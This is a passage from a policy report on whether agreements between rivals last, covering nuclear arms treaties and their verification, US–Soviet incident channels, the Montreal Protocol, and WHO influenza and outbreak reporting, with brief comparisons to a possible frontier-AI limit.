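Each team then shipped its own instruments to the other's site, where dozens of its specialists lived and worked for weeks. They ran a cable down a shaft near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measured how fast it shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which they used to calculate the yield. Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosion, so both sides could compare the two methods on an event they had measured together. The Nevada test took place on 17 August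 1988 and the one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

Negotiators used the results to write a new verification protocol, which the presidents signed in June 1990. It let each country measure the other's larger tests on site, using devices that kept the visitors' cables from picking up anything about the weapon's design. The 1974 treaty finally entered into force that December. The two countries rarely used the protocol, because the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test and the United States stopped in 1992. Still, this is a rare case of joint testing (level 2 in this report's terms) leading directly to a binding limit (level 4). The two governments could run the experiment without trusting each other's intentions, as long as they agreed on how to read an instrument.

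### How the ABM, INF and New START treaties ended

Finke surveyed eight sets of arms and environmental agreements and found none that specifies in advance when its purpose has been fulfilled. Most let a party leave, and the ABM Treaty and the NPT require a withdrawing party to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue states". By then Russia was poor, no longer had parity with the United States, and had no way to impose serious consequences for the withdrawal. Russia abandoned START II, which had never entered into force, but Vladimir Putin signed SORT with Bush before the notice period ended.

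Cheating and competition from a non-member together ended the INF Treaty. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, when inspectors could no longer visit its factories. The United States first publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge and complained in turn about American missile defence launchers in Europe. The United States did not give notice of withdrawal until February 2019, so the delay between violation and response (k in the repeated game) was about ten years. President Donald Trump also cited China, which had never joined and was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to both members. An American admiral had told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if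 China had been a member.

The two main treaties on conventional forces in Europe eroded in a similar way. In 2007 Russia stopped implementing the CFE Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and it formally left in 2023. The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, as well as from the INF Treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2023). Russia left Open Skies a year later.

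New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. It began to fail years before it expired. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. To return, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and future talks to cover French and British weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June, as the State Department (2025) reported to Congress.

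New START's limits held up longer than its verification measures. American reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. On this evidence, inspections worked for 9 years, data exchanges for 12, and the limits for nearly all 15. The treaty formally survived to its last day, but anyone forecasting whether it would keep working would have needed to specify whether that meant the inspections, the data exchanges or the limits.

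### What has replaced New START

No agreement has replaced New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, the senior State Department official responsible for arms control, then said he knew of no such agreement (RFE/RL, *New START*). Russia's foreign minister said in February 2026 that his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching promise, and neither country is entitled to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

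Talks on a successor have been slow to start. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It gave no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The three leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which the five recognised nuclear powers had affirmed in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

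Xi gave a small sign of movement by not repeating China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But disputes over other issues threaten any successor treaty more than they did most earlier ones. During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other quarrels, though they did not always succeed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Russia now rejects this separation as a matter of policy, and China suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. If both countries keep linking these issues, a dispute over territory or trade can end nuclear cooperation even when the nuclear danger has not changed.

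### Warning channels at sea and after Chernobyl

American and Soviet warships collided in April 1970 and October 1971. Naval officers then negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The agreement bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships, specifies which signals captains should use, and provides for a yearly review and for complaints through naval attachés. It does not limit the size or weapons of either navy, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

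The agreement had its hardest test after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreed channel and the harassment stopped, according to the American fleet commander quoted by the Naval Historical Foundation (2016). This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the agreement changed what ships did during a crisis. It did less in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ships that were trying to exercise a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. In response, the two governments negotiated a separate, shared interpretation of the law on such passage, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Reviews of the agreement have sometimes lapsed for several years, but the two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to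 the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

The closest precedent for a multilateral warning system is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, a response to the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force in October. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it.

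The convention covers accidents that release, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the agency, what happened, where and when. It must then supply the details others need to protect their people, such as the likely cause, the weather and the path of the release. Every member names a contact point available day and night. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

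No member has left the convention, but whether it still works is harder to judge. It doesn't specify how large a release must be before a member must report it, much as the US–China incident channel has no alert threshold. In the autumn of 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no government sent a notification. Other countries learned of the release only from their own detectors.

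### Do modest agreements outlast limits on weapons?

Agreements to prevent dangerous incidents appear to last. Saradzhyan lists 13 arrangements between Washington and Moscow for preventing incidents and building confidence. In January 2020, eight were in force, two had been suspended and two were of unclear status. He gives no status for the last, a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles at least a day in advance. Russia still appeared to be honouring it in 2023, when it suspended New START but said it would keep giving notice of missile tests, according to Hypefresh's *Russia Will Continue to Give the US Advance Notice*. Russia therefore gave up the data exchange that accompanied a weapons limit but kept the warnings that helped it avoid a dangerous misunderstanding.

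But many modest arrangements have stopped working too. Both suspended arrangements were working groups that met to discuss policy, and they stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. High-level talks between the two militaries broke off in 2021, shortly before the full invasion of Ukraine, and resumed only in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The resumption was announced on the day New START expired. The militaries had kept an emergency channel in the meantime, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. Governments risk little by canceling a meeting to show displeasure, whereas cutting an emergency line would endanger their own forces.

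The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that borrowed heavily from the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, including its annual consultations, but left out its system of signals between ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement therefore consisted mostly of meetings. China called off the talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not return to them until April 2024.

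Some of the limits have also survived. The Partial Test Ban and the NPT are among the oldest agreements in the table, and both forbid something important. Like the hotline, they required little of the superpowers, which predicts survival better than whether an agreement limits anything. Survival also depends on legal form. SALT I, START I and New START had final dates, so they would have ended even if relations had been excellent. The Incidents at Sea Agreement renews automatically every three years unless a party objects, and neither government has a reason to cancel an idle hotline. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the presidents' secure line existed but that nobody was using it. The apparent durability of modest agreements is therefore partly just formal survival.

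### Did the treaties change what states did?

A more damaging objection is that arms control lasted because it required nothing of states. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues of treaties in general that states mostly comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) argues more bluntly that arms control works only between states that do not need it.

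SORT fits this description almost perfectly. Its warhead limit was to apply on a single day, 31 December 2012, it had no inspections of its own, and New START replaced it before then. SALT I let warhead numbers climb. Even the Incidents at Sea agreement, the favourite model for new agreements, served each navy's other aims more than any shared wish for safety, according to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, a study of the American negotiating records from a Chinese perspective.

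The best evidence that arms control treaties restrained weapons programmes, at least in the treaties' later years, is what happened when they ended. In August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a type that the treaty had banned. After leaving the ABM Treaty, it deployed missile defences in Europe, which Global Zero's *From SALT to START* says helped spur Russia's nuclear modernisation. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's last day. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the US and Russian arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every warhead it could, although it thinks a full build-up very unlikely.

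A sceptic could argue that when a government leaves a treaty in order to build weapons, the buildup that follows is weak evidence that the treaty had restrained it in earlier decades. That is probably right for most of the ABM Treaty's life, but it is less convincing for the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaties also supplied information, which was useful even when the limits did not constrain either side. Without it, planners have to assume the worst about forces they can no longer inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* adds that regular contact over a treaty can give early warning that the treaty is eroding.

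The INF Treaty and New START are the agreements in this record most like a limit on frontier AI that requires sacrifices from its parties. Both lasted long enough to be useful, and in both cases inspections stopped years before the treaty ended.

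## Why has the Montreal Protocol lasted?

The Montreal Protocol limits or bans the chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It has been in force since January 1989, every UN member has ratified it, and no country is known to have withdrawn. It lasted because complying turned out to be cheap, staying outside it looked expensive, and its members could tighten the rules as they learned more. All three conditions were less favorable for the treaties that limited nuclear weapons.

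### From a research treaty to binding cuts

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments were slow to accept limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and sharing information but, as Finke notes, imposed no binding cuts. It did set up regular meetings and a procedure for adding stricter protocols.

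Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but it probably influenced the 1987 text less than people often assume, because nobody had yet established its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, played down its influence on the talks in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. The research flights that linked the hole to chlorine were still under way when 24 countries agreed on the Protocol in September 1987. The results of those flights had more influence on the later decisions to turn a partial cut into a ban.

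### Cuts that members could tighten

The original Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the twentieth century. As amended up to 2018, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets deadlines of 1994 for cutting that use by 75 per cent and 1996 for ending it, except for uses that the members agree are essential.

The members could move this fast because the Protocol lets them speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without ratification. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member about six months after notification, whereas an amendment, which adds new chemicals, binds only the countries that ratify it. If consensus fails, an adjustment can pass by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. A government can therefore be bound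 by a limit it voted against. Its protection is that it can leave on a year's notice once it has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years.

The protocol's members must review its limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments from expert panels. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technical panels were especially important because they brought in engineers from the industries that used CFCs. These engineers could tell governments which uses their industries could already do without, so each round of cuts rested on evidence that it was feasible.

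### Time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. They still had to reach the same end point, and they had to stop using CFCs by 2010.

In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in poorer ones. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. In 2023 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. If a developing country cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived, it may notify the other members, who then suspend non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

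Payments of this kind create the new problem of getting donors to keep paying. Barrett argued in an earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that the fund mainly moved the difficulty from cutting rich countries' emissions to getting those countries to pay for cuts elsewhere.

### How the trade ban changed the choice

The Protocol also bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stays outside but obeys the limits and reports its data can be exempt, so the ban targets free riders. The negotiators considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, though experts found this impractical.

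*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates how such a ban works with an example of five identical countries. Each country that cuts its emissions gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. A country that does not cut saves 5. Free trade is worth 3 to a country for each partner, or 12 with all four.

Suppose the other four countries have joined. Without a trade ban, the fifth gets 5 × 2 + 12 = 22 if it joins and 4 × 2 + 5 + 12 = 25 if it stays out, so it free-rides. With a ban, a country that stays out loses all its trade with the four members and gets only 4 × 2 + 5 = 13, less than the 22 it still gets by joining.

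| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without the ban, staying out is always better by 3. Under the ban, a country should join if it expects three others to join, but stay out if it expects only two. The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, in which the danger is that too few countries go first.

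The Protocol dealt with that danger by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Early members did not risk making cuts alone. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar rule on groups of five students in Germany. With the payoffs above, 19 of 20 groups tried the linked game when any single player could trigger it, and 4 of those failed to coordinate. When the game started only after three players had committed, 19 groups again tried it and almost all succeeded.

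A threat to cut off trade also has to be believable, since carrying it out hurts both sides. Barrett argues that this one was believable because of leakage. If CFC production moved to countries outside the Protocol, members would bear the costs of the cuts and still lose the ozone, so they had their own reasons to block the trade. By his account, they never had to impose the ban, which makes its effect hard to measure, but the order in which countries joined provides some evidence. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify.

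Russia was the only great power to test the threat. In the mid-1990s it warned that it could not meet the 1996 deadline, and the other members implied that they would restrict its trade. Barrett credits this pressure with bringing Russia back into compliance. But foreign donors also paid to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000, so it is unclear from this case what the threat alone would have achieved.

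### Substitutes and self-interest

The trade ban probably mattered less to the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, which had good reason to cut them whatever other countries did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports a US government estimate that the Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. The estimated benefits of acting alone were still about $1.4 trillion, so on these figures the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

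The low cost depended on substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely and the alternatives were too expensive to compete with CFCs. It resumed the work as limits approached, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. Barrett points out that the companies making the old chemicals were also best placed to make the replacements, and that the Protocol created a market for the replacements by restricting the old ones. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the agreement. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists the availability of substitutes, a danger that was simple to explain, and strong scientific agreement about its cause among the conditions that made ozone protection unusually easy. A forecaster in 1985 would have seen only some of these advantages.

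### The CFC-11 emissions

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling as leaks from old foam and equipment dwindled. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a northern source. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

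In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11, and the researchers used weather models to work out where that air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest could not be located in the same way because much of the world is too far from any such station.

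The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. A companion study found a large drop in emissions from eastern China.

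The delay, k in the repeated game, was about six years, long enough for the offenders to profit. The Protocol survived it because the extra emissions threatened no other country's security and did limited damage to the ozone layer. The episode was also a milder test than the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk or Russia's banned missile, because the evidence pointed to private firms breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government could correct the breach without giving up anything it valued.

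### Ozone recovery and the Kigali Amendment

The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to the American agencies NASA and NOAA, with an average area of about 18.7 million square kilometres during peak season. A hole's size in any year depends heavily on the weather, and several holes earlier in the decade were large. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica is a steadier measure, and it had fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

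The parties have since extended the Protocol to address climate change. Many CFC substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases them down. It entered into force in 2019 and had more than 160 parties by 2025. China accepted it in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022, when relations between them were poor.

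| Group | Limit in 2026, as share of baseline | Next cut | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 60% | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 100% | 90% from 2029 | 20% from 2045 |
| A later group, including India | None yet | Freeze at 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

China's HFC limit is still only a freeze. It is also generous, because the baseline is average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of an older allowance for another class of chemicals. China's acceptance of the limit is therefore weaker evidence of lasting restraint than the CFC ban. Compliance has also been incomplete. The amendment requires factories to destroy HFC-23, a potent by-product, as far as practicable, but atmospheric measurements up to 2023 implied far higher emissions than governments reported.

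### Why Kyoto fared worse

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gases by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries and had no trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target, and it withdrew in 2012. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period. Barrett explains that this deterred nobody because a country could insist on a looser target for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again.

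Comparing the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols as a whole reveals little about the effect of design, because nearly every economic activity emits greenhouse gases, while a few companies made most CFCs. HFCs allow a fairer comparison because both treaties have covered them. Kyoto grouped them with carbon dioxide and let companies in developing countries sell credits for destroying HFC-23. Barrett cites a calculation that paying for the destruction directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant they were built to make, which gave them a reason to produce more. The Montreal system gave HFCs their own schedule, with obligations for every member and a trade ban. Design made a difference even when the gas was the same, although the later negotiators could also learn from Kyoto's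 mistakes.

### How much does the case say about rivals?

The Protocol has always had rivals among its members. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War. As a concession to the Soviet five-year plan, one clause let a country count CFC plants already under construction if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. The Protocol continued after the Soviet Union dissolved and through the first years of the US–China trade war, when China acted against CFC-11.

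But the protocol did not require rivals to limit each other's power. Armed forces used related chemicals, called halons, to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but no state could threaten another by making more of them, so Grieco's and Powell's worry about unequal gains hardly arose. The conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose either, because scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect Chinese emissions without entering a Chinese factory.

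The trade ban is also a poor guide to keeping a great power in an agreement. It worked on countries that needed the members' markets more than the members needed theirs. Cutting off the United States or China would hurt everyone else badly, and Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible. The United States joined because the cuts served its interests, and China joined once there was money to help pay for its cuts.

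The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that political hostility alone does not have to end a binding agreement. It is weak evidence about agreements whose parties compete strategically over the thing being limited, and counting it as one full success alongside the INF Treaty and New START would make the base rate for such agreements too optimistic.

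## How have disease surveillance networks fared under rivalry?

Laboratories in rival countries have exchanged influenza viruses since 1952 through the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. The exchange continued through the Cold War and the COVID-19 pandemic, and has survived, with some damage, since the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Governments have been far less reliable about announcing dangerous outbreaks on their own territory. Stations in Japan and South Korea could detect CFC-11 emissions from China, but in the first weeks of an epidemic other countries often depend on what the affected government chooses to tell them.

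### How a local sample becomes a vaccine strain

Influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating their vaccines. The network that tracks these changes, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), had 152 national influenza centres in early 2025, according to *The Fate of Flu*, a study by the American advocacy group Public Citizen. Seven collaborating centres do the more detailed work. The WHO lists them in Australia, Britain, China, Japan, Russia and the United States.

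The process begins with swabs from patients. A national centre tests them and reports the results to a shared database, FluNet, as often as every week. It then ships a selection of viruses to a collaborating centre. Under PAHO's *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, it chooses from samples collected in the last four to eight weeks and gives priority to viruses it cannot identify, clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks. (PAHO is the WHO's regional office for the Americas.)

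The collaborating centre grows the virus and checks whether the current vaccine would still work against it. Technicians take blood serum from ferrets that have had a reference strain of flu and measure how far they can dilute it before it stops blocking the new virus. If the serum is at least a quarter as potent against the new virus as against the reference strain, the two viruses count as similar. By this test, more than 99 per cent of the H1N1 viruses that the Melbourne centre analysed in 2025 were similar to the corresponding strain in that year's southern hemisphere vaccine, but only 43 per cent of the H3N2 viruses were (Varsani, Miller and colleagues, *Report on influenza viruses received and tested*, 2026).

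Experts from the centres compare such results twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's next flu season and in September for the southern hemisphere's. They recommend vaccine strains, and the laboratories supply manufacturers with viruses suitable for mass production. Production takes about six months.

States keep contributing because the burden is small and they benefit. A country that sends virus samples makes it more likely that the vaccine will match the strains its own people catch. Poorer countries also receive test materials, training and help with shipping. A government could read the published recommendations without contributing, but it would gain almost nothing by free-riding. Reporting seasonal flu doesn't embarrass governments either. In Axelrod's terms, the temptation to defect (T) is hardly larger than the reward for cooperating (R), if it is larger at all.

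Hay and McCauley (2018) note in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* that virus sharing was part of the network from the outset. But politics left gaps in its coverage. The People's Republic of China did not belong to the WHO in 1957, when a new pandemic strain emerged there, and the network learned of the strain only after it had spread beyond the mainland.

### Smallpox: shared vaccine and a hidden outbreak

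The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 and returned in the mid-1950s. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the organisation eradicate smallpox worldwide, and his government offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive tropical heat. The United States was then more interested in malaria, and the smallpox programme remained short of money until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign.

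An American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign. By Henderson's account, the WHO's director-general expected it to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame. The Soviet Union eventually supplied well over a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States paid for a large programme in West and Central Africa and sent many of the field staff. Teams looked for new cases and vaccinated the people around them, so they could stop the disease without vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which the superpowers backed opposite sides.

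The historian Erez Manela has used the smallpox eradication campaign to argue that the Cold War was also a period of extensive superpower cooperation. Neither government had to give up anything it valued, and eradication would let both stop vaccinating their own populations. The work also had an end point, so neither had to fund it indefinitely.

Yet in 1971, during the same campaign, the Soviet Union concealed a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three in Aralsk, a port in Kazakhstan. Soviet authorities sealed off the city and vaccinated its residents but did not inform the WHO. The outbreak became widely known in the West only in 2002, when Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas published a study of it. A former Soviet general blamed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, but other specialists doubt this. If he was right, an honest report would have exposed a secret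 weapons programme. Soviet officials could therefore cooperate generously on routine work and still hide an outbreak that other countries needed to know about.

### SARS and the duty to report

SARS, then a new disease, appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. China reported it to the WHO only in February 2003, and its officials kept understating the spread until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, contradicted them in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339. International rules at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had arguably broken no treaty.

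The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced that short list with a general duty. A government must assess an urgent event within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, or it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Governments must always report certain diseases, including SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm news reports and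 other unofficial information, so a government gains less by staying silent. But the Regulations contain no penalty for hiding an outbreak, and in practice they have not protected governments that report promptly from travel and trade restrictions. Several countries suspended flights from Mexico or banned its pork after it reported a new influenza virus in 2009. Dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days of South Africa announcing the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021.

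A simple calculation shows how much outside detection then has to achieve. Suppose a prompt report costs a government C in lost trade and embarrassment but brings help worth H. If it stays silent, others find out anyway with probability q, and it then pays C plus an extra cost D for the concealment. Reporting is the better choice when

C − H ≤ q(C + D), or q ≥ (C − H)/(C + D).

With C = 10, H = 1 and D = 5, the government will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery, q, is at least 60 per cent. If the help, H, is worth 4 instead, 40 per cent is enough. The Regulations raised q by letting the WHO use unofficial sources, but did little to reduce C. A local official may also weigh the decision differently from the national government, because he could lose his job over the bad news.

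### Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1

Virus sharing broke down over who benefited from it. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, largely stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Rich countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines, so Indonesia could expect to supply the virus and then be unable to buy the vaccine. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country.

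Negotiators took four years to answer the complaint. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, a vaccine manufacturer that receives viruses from the network signs a contract to provide benefits in return, such as a share of its vaccine output during a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay towards it each year. WHO's *Virus sharing* describes a public database that lets countries see where their samples have gone and what tests laboratories have run on them.

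This quarrel resembles Grieco's problem of unequal gains, except that Indonesia feared going without vaccine rather than being conquered. Contracts could settle that fear, but they did not end withholding. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had held back samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, for more than a year despite American requests. Laboratories share seasonal viruses much more reliably than rarer ones that could have great commercial or strategic value.

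### COVID-19: early warnings and the search for origins

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website and from an outside disease-alert service. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues privately. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon after, but officials withheld the genome until one team published it without permission on 11 January, according to an Associated Press investigation. China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on 20 January.

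Unofficial sources raised the alarm, as they were meant to under the Regulations, but they could not supply information that only Chinese hospitals and laboratories had. China says it informed the world openly and in good time.

The search for the virus's origin went worse. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 but did not receive the raw data on the earliest known patients, and that July China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group reported that it still lacked hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and information on biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories. It found that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. Rivalry had made openness riskier for Chinese officials, because American politicians were demanding compensation and the officials could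 expect an admission of fault to become evidence against them.

Routine influenza work continued while Wuhan was under lockdown. On 28 February 2020, the WHO's experts recommended an influenza vaccine for the northern hemisphere that included one strain from Guangdong and another from Washington State.

### The American exit and the flow of samples

President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped communicating with the WHO's influenza staff and sending data to FluNet. It still reported human infections with novel influenza viruses under the Regulations, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Routine exchange stopped while emergency reports continued, the reverse of what happened in Wuhan. The break was short, and within weeks the CDC confirmed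 that it would join the February meeting on vaccine strains.

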